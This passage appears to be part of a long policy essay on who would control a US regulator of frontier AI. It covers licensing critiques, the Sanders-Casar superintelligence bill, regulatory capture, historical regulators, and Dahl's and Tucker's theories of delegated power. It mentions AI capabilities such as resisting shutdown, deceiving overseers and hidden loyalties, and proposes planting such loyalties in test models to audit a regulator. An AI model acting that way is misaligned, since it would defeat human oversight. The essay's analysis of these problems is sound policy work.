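### Kapoor and Narayanan on nonproliferation

A month before Howard, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licences would both fail and concentrate power. They were criticising nonproliferation, an approach borrowed from nuclear weapons policy that lets only approved organisations build the most advanced systems.

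Critics argue that falling training costs will make licensing ineffective. Falcon, then one of the best open models, took 384 specialised chips 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At $1.44 an hour, the lowest rental price they quote, that is roughly $800,000. They also report that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of training frontier models fell at the same rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, and regulators would have many more developers to watch. Licensing would work for a few years at most, and even that would require giving governments "extraordinary powers" unless every capable developer complied voluntarily.

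Kapoor and Narayanan add that relying on a few models creates dangers. One security flaw could expose thousands of applications, and a job applicant rejected by one model could be rejected everywhere. The few companies that run popular chatbots could also set the limits of acceptable speech and influence opinion on a massive scale. A regulator that could attach conditions to those chatbots would gain some of this influence.

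The two halves of their case are in tension, because a licence that nobody can enforce does not keep competitors out. Both could still be partly true if universities and law-abiding companies obeyed while criminals and foreign governments did not. Society would then lose openness without gaining much safety. The cost argument is also stronger against a rule covering a fixed level of capability than against one covering only the leading models, because older capabilities become cheaper, but staying ahead of everyone else still takes enormous computing power.

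*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. It recommends resilience, meaning stronger defences across society, instead of trying to stop AI from spreading. An email filter, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. This is good advice if defenders have time to prepare. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that they will, since organisations' slowness to adopt AI did not hold it back.

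### The reply, and the price of open access

Howard was answering *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues had published a few days earlier. He notes that many of them had links to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that regulating uses may not be enough because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and capabilities can spread quickly. It recommends safety standards, reporting requirements that let the government see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing.

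Anderljung and colleagues would require licenses only for the riskiest activities, and they warned that licensing could be too burdensome for the models of 2023. Most AI would then stay open to everyone. But the licensed AI would also be the most powerful, so a narrow scope reduces Howard's problem without removing it.

The stronger argument for restricting access is that publishing a model's weights spreads its dangerous abilities along with its power, and nobody can recall the copies. Suppose that 100 million people can use a model without safeguards, and that one in ten million of them would use it to attempt mass murder. Defenders would have to stop all ten attempts.

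Howard replies that most people are good and that defenders will have the same AI. This argument is plausible for software, because a tool that finds a flaw can often help fix it, but much less plausible for a new biological virus. Even if AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would need months to test, make and distribute it.

Howard also warns that the effects of bad regulation may be impossible to undo. Congress can repeal a licensing law, though those who profit from it will resist, whereas model weights cannot be recalled once published. This difference favours restricting particular abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving access to everything else as wide as possible. Such a law would give officials less leverage, but they would still have to decide which abilities to restrict.

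### The powers in the Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would create much broader powers. Sanders said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The sponsors therefore agree with Howard that control of AI brings power, but would move much of that control to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

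| Power over advanced AI | What kind of power it is |
|---|---|
| Review plans before development and authorize companies to develop systems | Veto |
| Approve each system before deployment | Veto |
| Order a system offline or disable it | Veto over a system already in use |
| Order changes to a system and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities | Command |
| Supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence | Command |
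| Monitor and inspect systems throughout their life | Access to secrets |
| Adjust each year the computing threshold that defines advanced AI | Control over whom the law covers |

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI, generally meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. According to The Standard, the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who favoured a company could appoint officials who would approve its plans first.

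The yearly adjustment gives the secretary further discretion. If the computing needed for a given capability fell 44-fold in seven years, as it did for image classifiers, a system that needs 10²⁵ operations today would then need about 2.3 × 10²³. To keep covering that capability, the secretary would have to lower the threshold, which would also cover many smaller developers who would be exempt if it stayed the same.

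A separate ban covers "precursor" capabilities. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* lists them as substantially speeding up AI research, entering protected infrastructure without permission, resisting shutdown, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, self-improvement and deceiving human overseers. Existing systems may already have some of these capabilities. The sponsors wrote in a release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI. A department that decides what counts as "substantially" speeding up research could probably find grounds to stop most leading models.

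The penalties would make companies reluctant to test the department's interpretation in court. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorization, intellectual property and other assets, although Teknofilo reports that it could appeal.

The regulator proposed in the bill would be a cabinet department, with almost no insulation from the president. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, promises "independent scientific and technical advice" from a board of experts, but the board would only advise. The bill therefore shows how much gatekeeping power some lawmakers are willing to create, but not how an insulated regulator would use that power.

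Justin Haskins concentrates on politicization in The Blaze's *Bern notice*, which he wrote before the sponsors introduced the bill. He takes the dangers of AI seriously but fears that officials could use these powers to limit lawful activity, favour politically connected companies or promote an ideology. He prefers regulation by the states, because capturing one state's regulator would not give anyone control of AI nationwide, though he accepts that 50 sets of rules would cause serious compliance problems. State rules might also disperse power less than he expects, since a developer that cannot afford to leave a large state's market may apply that state's conditions everywhere.

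The sponsors respond that private control is worse. Casar told reporters that letting companies set rules by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That is a good argument for binding rules, but not for giving one secretary all these powers. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously and asked for "a more measured approach".

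Both versions of the bill remained in committee in early December. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants her party to take up the measures on its first day in control. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump could veto it.

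### Robert Moses and New York's public authorities

Robert Moses shaped New York's roads, bridges and parks from the 1920s to the 1960s without ever winning an election. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) traces much of his power to the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public corporation he ran for more than thirty years. The authority kept the tolls from its bridges, so Moses did not depend on the mayor or governor for money. The mayor could remove him only on formal charges.

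The authority's debts also protected Moses. Legislators had expected the authority to pay off its bridge and then close. In 1937 Moses drafted amendments that let it keep issuing new bonds, and its powers became part of its contracts with the bondholders. The US Constitution bars states from impairing contracts, so lawmakers could not easily take those powers back while any bonds remained unpaid.

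President Roosevelt tried to force Moses out in 1934 by threatening to withhold federal money, but his administration gave way after a public outcry. Mayor John Lindsay tried to take over the authority in 1966 but failed in the state legislature. By then Moses had spread contracts, legal fees and insurance business among people who could defend him. He also had engineers and finished plans ready whenever federal money arrived, so mayors often had to accept his road or go without one.

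Moses lost power because his opponents were unusually lucky. In 1962 he offered his resignation from his state parks posts as a threat, and Governor Nelson Rockefeller accepted it. Six years later the state merged Triborough into a new transport authority. The bondholders had a strong legal case against the merger, but Chase Manhattan Bank, which represented them and was run by the governor's brother David, settled. No election or court ruling had overcome the authority's legal protections.

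Critics of Caro's account include Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson, who stress in *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007) that other American cities built similar roads with federal money, so New York might have built many of its roads without Moses.

Like Moses, an AI regulator funded by licence fees would not depend on yearly budgets, though Congress could forbid it to borrow. But Moses could order things built, clear whole neighbourhoods and choose who got the contracts, while a licensing board would have no construction money to hand out. His victims also knew what he had done to them, whereas a company that gave in to a regulator privately might leave no public trace. Since *Slaughter*, Congress cannot give the heads of a federal licensing commission Moses's protection from dismissal, although that ruling does not bind the states.

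### The Atomic Energy Commission and its committee in Congress

The Atomic Energy Commission drew its power from control over knowledge. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project and gave it five civilian members whom the president could remove only for cause. The commission owned the country's nuclear fuel and nearly all the means of making it. Information about producing fuel or weapons was secret by default, even if a private scientist had discovered it. From 1954 the commission also licensed private reactors while promoting the industry that built them.

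Congress supervised the Atomic Energy Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep the committee fully informed, and the committee could write nuclear legislation itself, which joint committees normally cannot do. Few other members of Congress knew enough to contradict it. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963), judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. It often pressed the commission to expand nuclear power faster, so its access to secrets did little for people who wanted more caution.

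Control of secrets gave the Atomic Energy Commission leverage over its critics. In 1954 it voted four to one to withdraw the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He could still speak in public, but he no longer had access to classified information. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed. The commission also withheld a study from 1964 and 1965 which found that an accident at a large reactor could be much worse than an earlier report had suggested. The public did not see the results until 1973.

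The commission never controlled nuclear policy alone. Three of its five members advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman ordered one anyway in 1950. The commission's hold on civilian nuclear power weakened as expertise spread to universities and environmental groups. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled that it had not properly applied a new environmental law to reactor licences. Critics also argued that one body should not both promote and regulate an industry. Congress divided the commission in 1974, giving its licensing work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

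An AI regulator would begin in a much weaker position than the Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited a government monopoly. Private companies built frontier AI and employ most of the people who understand it. Model weights are also harder to control than nuclear fuel, because anyone who obtains them can copy them, whereas producing the fuel requires large, visible plants. Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, and AI secrets would probably not last as long. The regulator's power would be much closer to the Commission's if Congress let officials classify private research, an idea that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* examines alongside licensing. Officials could then decide who may study and discuss the most advanced systems, as well as who may sell them.

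## How companies and a small group of experts can come to steer the regulator

Outsiders can also use a regulator's power over AI by influencing the people who run the regulator. The gatekeeper argument holds that some industries and professions will capture an insulated regulator, and that its insulation will then protect them. AI companies could capture it with money and information. A small community of specialists could capture it without intending to, because its members share employers, funders and assumptions.

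### How industries capture regulators

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry typically acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) predicts the same for AI rules, with companies like Google and Facebook shaping the laws meant to constrain them.

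The theory depends on companies having a stronger motive than customers to influence officials. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new companies, so that each of 100 million customers pays $2 more a year and five existing companies share the extra $200 million equally. Each company gains $40 million a year and has good reason to spend several million defending the rule. Hardly any customer would give up an afternoon to save $2, so officials hear mostly from the companies.

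Stigler found support for this in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railways had less business to lose to them.

*Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review by Ernesto Dal Bó, defines capture narrowly as a regulated monopoly manipulating the agency that oversees it, and broadly as special interests influencing any kind of government action. The broad definition suits AI better because companies can pressure Congress and the White House as well as a regulatory commission.

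Neither lobbying nor a bad rule is enough to prove capture. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley 2010) gives the example of the federal pipeline safety agency, which drew criticism after a gas explosion killed seven people in California. The energy industry might have captured the agency. But the agency might instead have lacked money, legal powers or competent staff, or society might have been unwilling to pay for safer pipelines. An investigator would have to find out what the industry did, what the agency did, and whether the agency would have acted differently without the pressure. The last is usually the hardest to establish.

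Bagley adds that capture is a matter of degree and that officials can take part in good faith. For example, they may depend on companies for information they have no way to check.

### Why AI companies are well placed

Frontier AI developers know much more about their systems than any government does. They also own most of the computing power needed to study those systems and employ many of the people who understand them. A regulator without comparable resources would have to ask the companies what their models can do, use their computers to check the answers, and hire from their staff.

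AI companies also influence the academics whom a regulator might consult instead. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that fund doctoral programmes, sponsor the main conferences on harm from algorithms, and pay scholars who publish under a university's name. It cites the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who writes that the companies create the environment in which AI research is done.

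The small number of frontier developers makes the industry easier to watch, which is one reason *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives for concentrating AI policy on frontier systems in the short term. But on Stigler's theory, a few large companies can also agree on a position and share the cost of lobbying for it much more easily than thousands of small ones can.

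Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, concludes that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. He worries about powerful organisations using safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Public support for AI safety offers little protection, because people may welcome a safety rule without noticing whom it keeps out of the market. Metcalf finds several proposed remedies inadequate. He explains why capture is likely but does not measure how often it happens.

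### What AI policy experts reported

The most detailed evidence on how AI companies influence American policy comes from 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted them in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

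| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer attention towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, brief and meet policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
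| Media capture | Shape news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Pay for campaigns, or offer favours | 4 |
| Private threats | Warn officials of lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

The channels the experts named most often are legal and hard to separate from ordinary expert advice. A former congressional aide remembered a hearing where ex-officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. Another expert compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

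Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mostly about weak rules or none at all, whereas Metcalf emphasizes strict rules that protect large companies. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not successfully commercialized their products. Another thought legal barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

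The first of these reasons is out of date, since Anthropic told a court in 2026 that it could lose several billion dollars in revenue that year. The second is still persuasive for newcomers, but it doesn't apply to rivalry among companies that can already afford the training. A strict testing rule could help whichever of them had already built the tests. The kind of capture to expect probably depends on the regulator's powers. Companies have reason to weaken a regulator that can only inspect and fine them, but if it grants licences, those that already hold one have reason to make licences harder to get.

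For the interview study, the researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and their counts record what experts considered important, not what changed a decision. Birhane and colleagues instead analyzed 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 capture mechanisms. Many involved framing public debate, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. But journalists write about conflict more than routine meetings, and the researchers say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Both studies also describe policymaking before any American AI regulator existed.

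### Whether protection from politicians keeps industry out

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow found that the usual ways of insulating an agency, such as a commission with several members and limits on dismissal, have limited effect. Supporters often expect insulated agencies to resist industry better, but according to a review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, many agencies with these protections have given in to industry pressure.

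Barkow therefore looked for features that make up for an industry's advantage over the public:

- A regulator can send its budget request directly to Congress, so that a friendly White House cannot starve it.
- Its leaders may need particular expertise, and a ban on later jobs with the companies they regulated can remove one temptation.
- State officials or other federal agencies can share the power to enforce its rules, so a company has to win over several bodies.
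- The regulator can publish what it learns and give consumer groups a formal role, which brings in people who will push the other way.

Barkow compared two agencies that protect consumers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had the traditional protections, and the Jotwell review calls it notoriously ineffective. Congress had just created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with several of the additional features, including its own funding, and Barkow hoped it would do better. Those features were meant to resist the financial industry, but they did not protect the bureau from the president. In 2020 the Supreme Court let presidents fire the bureau's director at will, and in February 2025 a new acting director ordered its staff to stop nearly all their work.

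Protecting an AI regulator from politicians could lower or raise industry influence, depending on how companies exert it. If they go through politicians, protection weakens that influence, because a commissioner who cannot be fired has less reason to care that a company head has called the president. But protection would do little to stop companies from shaping what officials believe through agenda-setting, academic funding, selective information or status, since an official who sincerely shares a company's view of the risks will hold it just as firmly with a secure job.

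Insulation could then remove a check on the companies, because a president who won office by promising to restrain them could replace commissioners who had grown too close to them only if the law allowed it. It is uncertain whether presidents would use this power against companies or for them. The executive acted in both directions in 2026, when it punished Anthropic and signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic and its competitors. The best design would therefore combine some protection from dismissal with Barkow's other features.

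Legal independence does not give a regulator expertise either. Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, surveyed senior agency officials in 2014 and 2020 and concluded that Democrats were wrong to reflexively defend the expertise and influence of independent agencies. An insulated regulator with weak technical staff would depend on companies more than a well-staffed department under the president would.

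Bagley proposes an investigative body inside the executive branch to detect capture that has already started at any federal agency, because inspectors general mostly look for fraud and waste and the Government Accountability Office may hesitate to examine Congress's part in the problem. The body could only report its findings. But a president who wanted to discredit an honest AI regulator could order it to investigate the regulator's supposed capture. A body that reported to Congress would be safer from the president but more exposed to the legislators whom companies lobby.

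### How market power and political power feed each other

Capture can grow over time because companies can use market power to gain political power, then use political power to gain more market power. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the Florentine bankers who became the city's rulers. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), he argues that companies with more market power are more able to buy influence and also need it more, because they have more profit to defend.

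The AI industry spends heavily to influence policy. Birhane and colleagues note that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. It is harder to show that this influence increases companies' market power, because a company may gain market share through a better product, and a policy that helps it may have other justifications.

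An insulated regulator could break Zingales's circle by making political influence less useful. If companies cannot obtain a licence by pleasing a senator, they have less reason to fund the senator's campaign. But they would have reason to influence the commissioners instead, and the circle would continue more slowly and less visibly. Because commissioners serve long terms, it would be worth spending years funding the research they read or the institutes where they once worked.

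How easily companies can steer the regulator depends as much on how many of them compete as on the regulator's design. Five developers with opposed interests may expose one another's attempts at influence, but a single dominant developer would have no such rival. A regulator that raises costs for newcomers could weaken this protection without intending to favour anyone.

### Steering without bribery

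Economists sometimes explain alliances over regulation with the story of the bootleggers and the Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally on those days. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, whose sincere concerns help large companies obtain rules that suit them. The advocates may still be right, since a rule can both protect the public and benefit a large company.

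Safety specialists could also steer a regulator. Few people can judge whether a frontier model has hidden objectives, and many of them have studied the same problems, attended the same conferences and worked for the same laboratories. If a commission hires mainly from this group, it may start out with the group's view of which dangers matter. Specialists who fear misuse by strangers, for example, may see restricted access as the cautious choice, even though it leaves company heads with exclusive access. An economist or a former election official might weigh those two dangers differently.

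This resembles what the law professor James Kwak called cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, know socially or admire. Kwak developed the idea to explain the failures of financial regulation before 2008. The evidence for it in AI is mixed. Interviewees raised concerns about status in seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, but none suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry as financial regulators did with banks.

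The specialists also disagree with one another. Birhane and her colleagues regard corporate influence on AI regulation as an emergency, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing altogether. Expert capture becomes likely when the regulator hires from only one of these camps. The Tobin Project, a research group, collected possible safeguards, including a diverse pool of independent experts and official "devil's advocates" who argue against an agency's prevailing view. These safeguards help only if the agency's leaders have to answer the objections.

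### Movement between laboratories, governments and funders

The specialist community is small enough that the same people often appear on several sides:

- Paul Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit that studies AI safety. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.
- Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, left the government in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic.
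- Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had also worked at OpenAI, and in 2025 she became the prime minister's adviser on AI.
- Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety research that is now called Coefficient Giving. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

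Companies also hire from legislatures. Wei and colleagues mention a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. In France, Cédric O was a government minister for digital affairs before he helped found the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act.

Funders can also pay for posts inside government. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy largely funded, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed saw such posts as a way to fill gaps in public funding. But one thought technically trained staff make congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation.

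The organisations have answers to these concerns. Horizon says that its funders do not choose or place its fellows. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on its website that two OpenAI researchers were advising it and that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of one of them. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the taskforce that became Britain's AI institute, the government said that he would sell his personal stakes in companies building such models.

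In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law that spared companies with yearly revenue below $500 million. That support is good evidence against a plan to crush start-ups. It is weaker evidence about competition among the largest developers, where a company that already spends heavily on safety could still gain from rules that make its rivals do the same.

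All these moves have an innocent explanation, because a government that wants to test frontier models needs people who have worked on them. None of the examples shows that anyone made a decision to please a former or future employer. Disclosure and selling shares address financial conflicts but not shared assumptions. A better test of whether industry ties affect evaluations would give the same model to evaluators with and without ties to its developer, hide its origin where possible, and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts rarely differed, the critics' case would be much weaker.

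Long bans on taking industry jobs after leaving the regulator would reduce officials' temptation to please companies, but would also discourage skilled people from joining. Wei and colleagues suggest better salaries and career prospects in government, and ethics offices that have expertise in the AI industry. Higher pay would help with recruitment, although no public salary is likely to match what a leading laboratory offers.

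### Dahl's case against rule by guardians

Even experts with no conflicts of interest might have no right to make some of the regulator's decisions. The political scientist Robert Dahl made this argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He called the opposing view guardianship, the idea that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. He thought control of nuclear weapons had already moved a long way towards it.

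His argument can be put as follows:

1. Guardians would need to know which ends are good for the public, which means would achieve those ends, and how much risk is worth taking.
2. Technical training teaches people about means in a narrow field, but gives them no special authority on ends or on acceptable risk.
3. Even people who begin with good judgement may use unchecked power for themselves.

Conclusion: technical skill does not entitle experts to rule, although citizens may still delegate particular tasks to them.

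Suppose that a new AI model would speed up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives, but has a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is:

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000.

On average, releasing the model saves 4,000 lives. Many people would still refuse, because they care more about avoiding an enormous catastrophe than about the average. An AI expert may be able to improve the one-in-10,000 estimate, but can judge no better than a nurse or a farmer whether to take the gamble.

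One difficulty with Dahl's argument is that estimates and values are hard to separate. An expert who thinks a danger is intolerable may read ambiguous evidence more pessimistically, and the public will see only the resulting number. Citizens also struggle to think about tiny probabilities. Dahl suggested a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for a year with expert help and announce their conclusions. An AI regulator could ask such a group how much risk to accept and leave the testing to its staff.

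Dahl's objection also applies to the present arrangement. Without a regulator, company heads decide how much risk the public bears, and they have even less claim to act as guardians than commissioners whom a president nominates and the Senate confirms. His argument therefore supports public control over the goals of AI policy more than it supports leaving AI unregulated.

### Tucker's conditions applied to AI

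Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to work out when a democracy may hand power to unelected officials. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise is not a sufficient reason, because an expert body could publish advice and let politicians decide. The better reason, in his view, is that insulated officials can commit to a goal. Politicians may agree on the goal and still abandon it when an election approaches, whereas these officials can build their reputations on achieving it.

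His book *Unelected Power* (2018) lists seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. The table applies them to setting interest rates and to regulating frontier AI.

| Tucker's condition | Setting interest rates | Regulating frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Yes, as an inflation rate | For particular dangers, but not for "safe AI" |
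| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Largely | The cost could be major, but preferences are still forming |
| Politicians struggle to commit to a settled policy | Yes | Yes, especially over their own use of AI |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Largely, for ordinary rate changes | Doubtful for the tools; many outside experts have company ties |
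| Officials make no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Largely | No, if they license general-purpose models |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Yes | Only with more technical staff |
| Public esteem can bind officials to the goal | Yes | Unknown |

The strongest case for an AI regulator rests on the commitment condition. A president may sincerely support limits on military AI and then want an exception during a crisis, or may let a favoured company skip a test so that it can release a product before an election. Congress cannot foresee every such case, so a body that gains nothing from the exception could uphold the original commitment more reliably.

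The condition about tools is much harder to meet. Central banks have raised interest rates many times and know roughly what happens when they do. Ball writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and thinks they will probably never solve these problems perfectly. A regulator might order a developer to remove a dangerous ability and be unable to tell whether the developer had succeeded.

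The fifth condition undermines the whole case for an insulated regulator. Tucker does not want unelected officials to make choices that materially shift political power, yet supporters want an AI regulator because AI could shift it. A defender can reply that the regulator would preserve the existing distribution of power, much as a court does when it enforces election law. That reply works for a rule that forbids secretly loyal military systems, but it is less convincing for a commission that decides which companies, parties and newspapers may use the strongest models, since any decision would shift power towards someone.

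The last two conditions depend on people outside the regulator. A congressional committee without its own engineers would have to accept either the regulator's account or the companies'. The desire for professional esteem may also restrain AI officials less than it restrains central bankers, who spend their careers in a profession that values low inflation. An AI official may care more about their standing among researchers, which could encourage rigour but could also reinforce the assumptions researchers share.

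Slides by Tucker (2023), also titled *Unelected Power*, distinguish powers that could satisfy his principles with a better design from powers that never could. An agency with the first kind has a legitimacy problem that legislators can fix, but they should keep the second kind under political control. By this standard, Congress could in principle delegate testing whether AI models help with biological weapons or have hidden loyalties, once it had debated and specified the tests. It should not delegate general authority over who may use AI and for what.

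Tucker's rules for agency design would also change several of the American proposals. He says an independent agency should not impose "ruinous fines" or bring criminal prosecutions, and should consult elected representatives before taking emergency measures that legislators never contemplated. A regulator that could take a company's intellectual property, or fine it $20 million a day, would be hard to reconcile with the first rule. Tucker also says members should have secure jobs, which American law no longer lets Congress guarantee to regulators with executive power. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (2026) proposes clearer statutes, stricter transparency and rules that stay fixed for a set period as partial substitutes for that job security.

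### How strong the central bank evidence is

Central banks are the most popular model for an insulated regulator partly because economists can measure their results. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Prices rose by about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and by more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so these countries seemed to have gained stable prices without lasting harm to output or jobs.

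Other economists doubted that independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that countries have independent central banks and low inflation because powerful financial industries want both. His argument suggests that a regulator's insulation lasts when an organised interest defends it. Banks have a reason to defend a central bank's independence because they lose money when inflation rises unexpectedly. An AI regulator may lack such a defender, since no comparable industry loses money when a president misuses AI.

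Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that central bank independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they accounted for differences such as openness to trade and government debt. In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan published a statistical review that combined 59 studies. They found that journals had favoured studies reporting an effect, but a real effect remained after they corrected for this.

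The evidence therefore supports a modest benefit in countries where governments obey the law. It does not carry over easily to AI, because nobody has tested whether the same arrangement works for a goal that is much harder to observe. A central bank's work in preventing financial crises may be a better comparison. Money and Banking points out that officials struggle to show success at this, because the law sets no numerical goal and much of the information is confidential to individual banks. An AI regulator would have both problems.

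### What an AI regulator could measure

The public can judge a central bank every month by comparing inflation with its target. In 2021 and 2022, the public could see that prices in the United States were rising rapidly despite the Federal Reserve's independence. An AI regulator's failure might go unnoticed until a catastrophe or a seizure of power.

Tucker suggests that legislators could define financial stability by how often they will tolerate a severe crisis. Congress could similarly tell an AI regulator to keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in 1,000 a year. Nobody could check this from experience alone. If each year carries the same independent risk, the number of catastrophe-free years needed to be 95% confident that the regulator had met the target is:

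ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.

A poor regulator could look successful for a long time. If it let the risk of catastrophe rise to 5% a year, the chance of ten years without one would still be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). After such a decade, supporters would credit the regulator's skill, while opponents would conclude that the danger had never existed.

Indirect measures would be more useful. An outside team could plant hidden loyalties in test models, mix them with normal ones and see how many the regulator finds. If the regulator found 40 out of 50, its true detection rate for that kind of loyalty would probably lie between about 67% and 89%. The results would also have to include how often it wrongly flagged a normal model, since a regulator could find every loyalty by flagging every model.

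Two other figures would bear directly on concentration of power. One is how many months pass between a company's first internal use of a new capability and the regulator's first test of it. The other is how many people can use each leading model without safeguards, and how many organisations they belong to. If the second figure kept falling while the regulator approved fewer releases, Congress would have early evidence that the regulator's caution was giving a small group exclusive access.

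Any of these measures could mislead. A regulator judged on how well it finds planted loyalties would learn to find the kinds that testers know how to plant, but a company head might invent another kind. Companies would supply much of the data on access, so someone would have to check their records. People from outside the group that trained the regulator's staff should design the tests, or the tests may miss the same dangers the regulator does.

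## How a political faction can capture an independent regulator and keep it

Political parties can capture a regulator more directly than companies or experts can, because elected politicians choose its members. A governing party can fill the board with loyalists, and the board's legal protections can then keep them there after the party loses an election. This is the danger in the last premise of the gatekeeper argument.

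### Why insulation protects fair and partisan boards alike

For-cause protection protects a commissioner who works for a party as fully as it protects an impartial one. It is hard to prove that partisanship amounts to misconduct. For example, a commissioner who handles friends' applications in a week and everyone else's in four months may not have broken any rule.

What insulation does therefore depends on who sits on the board and who governs:

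| | Government that would respect fair rules | Government that would abuse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fair board | Insulation makes little difference | Insulation protects the public |
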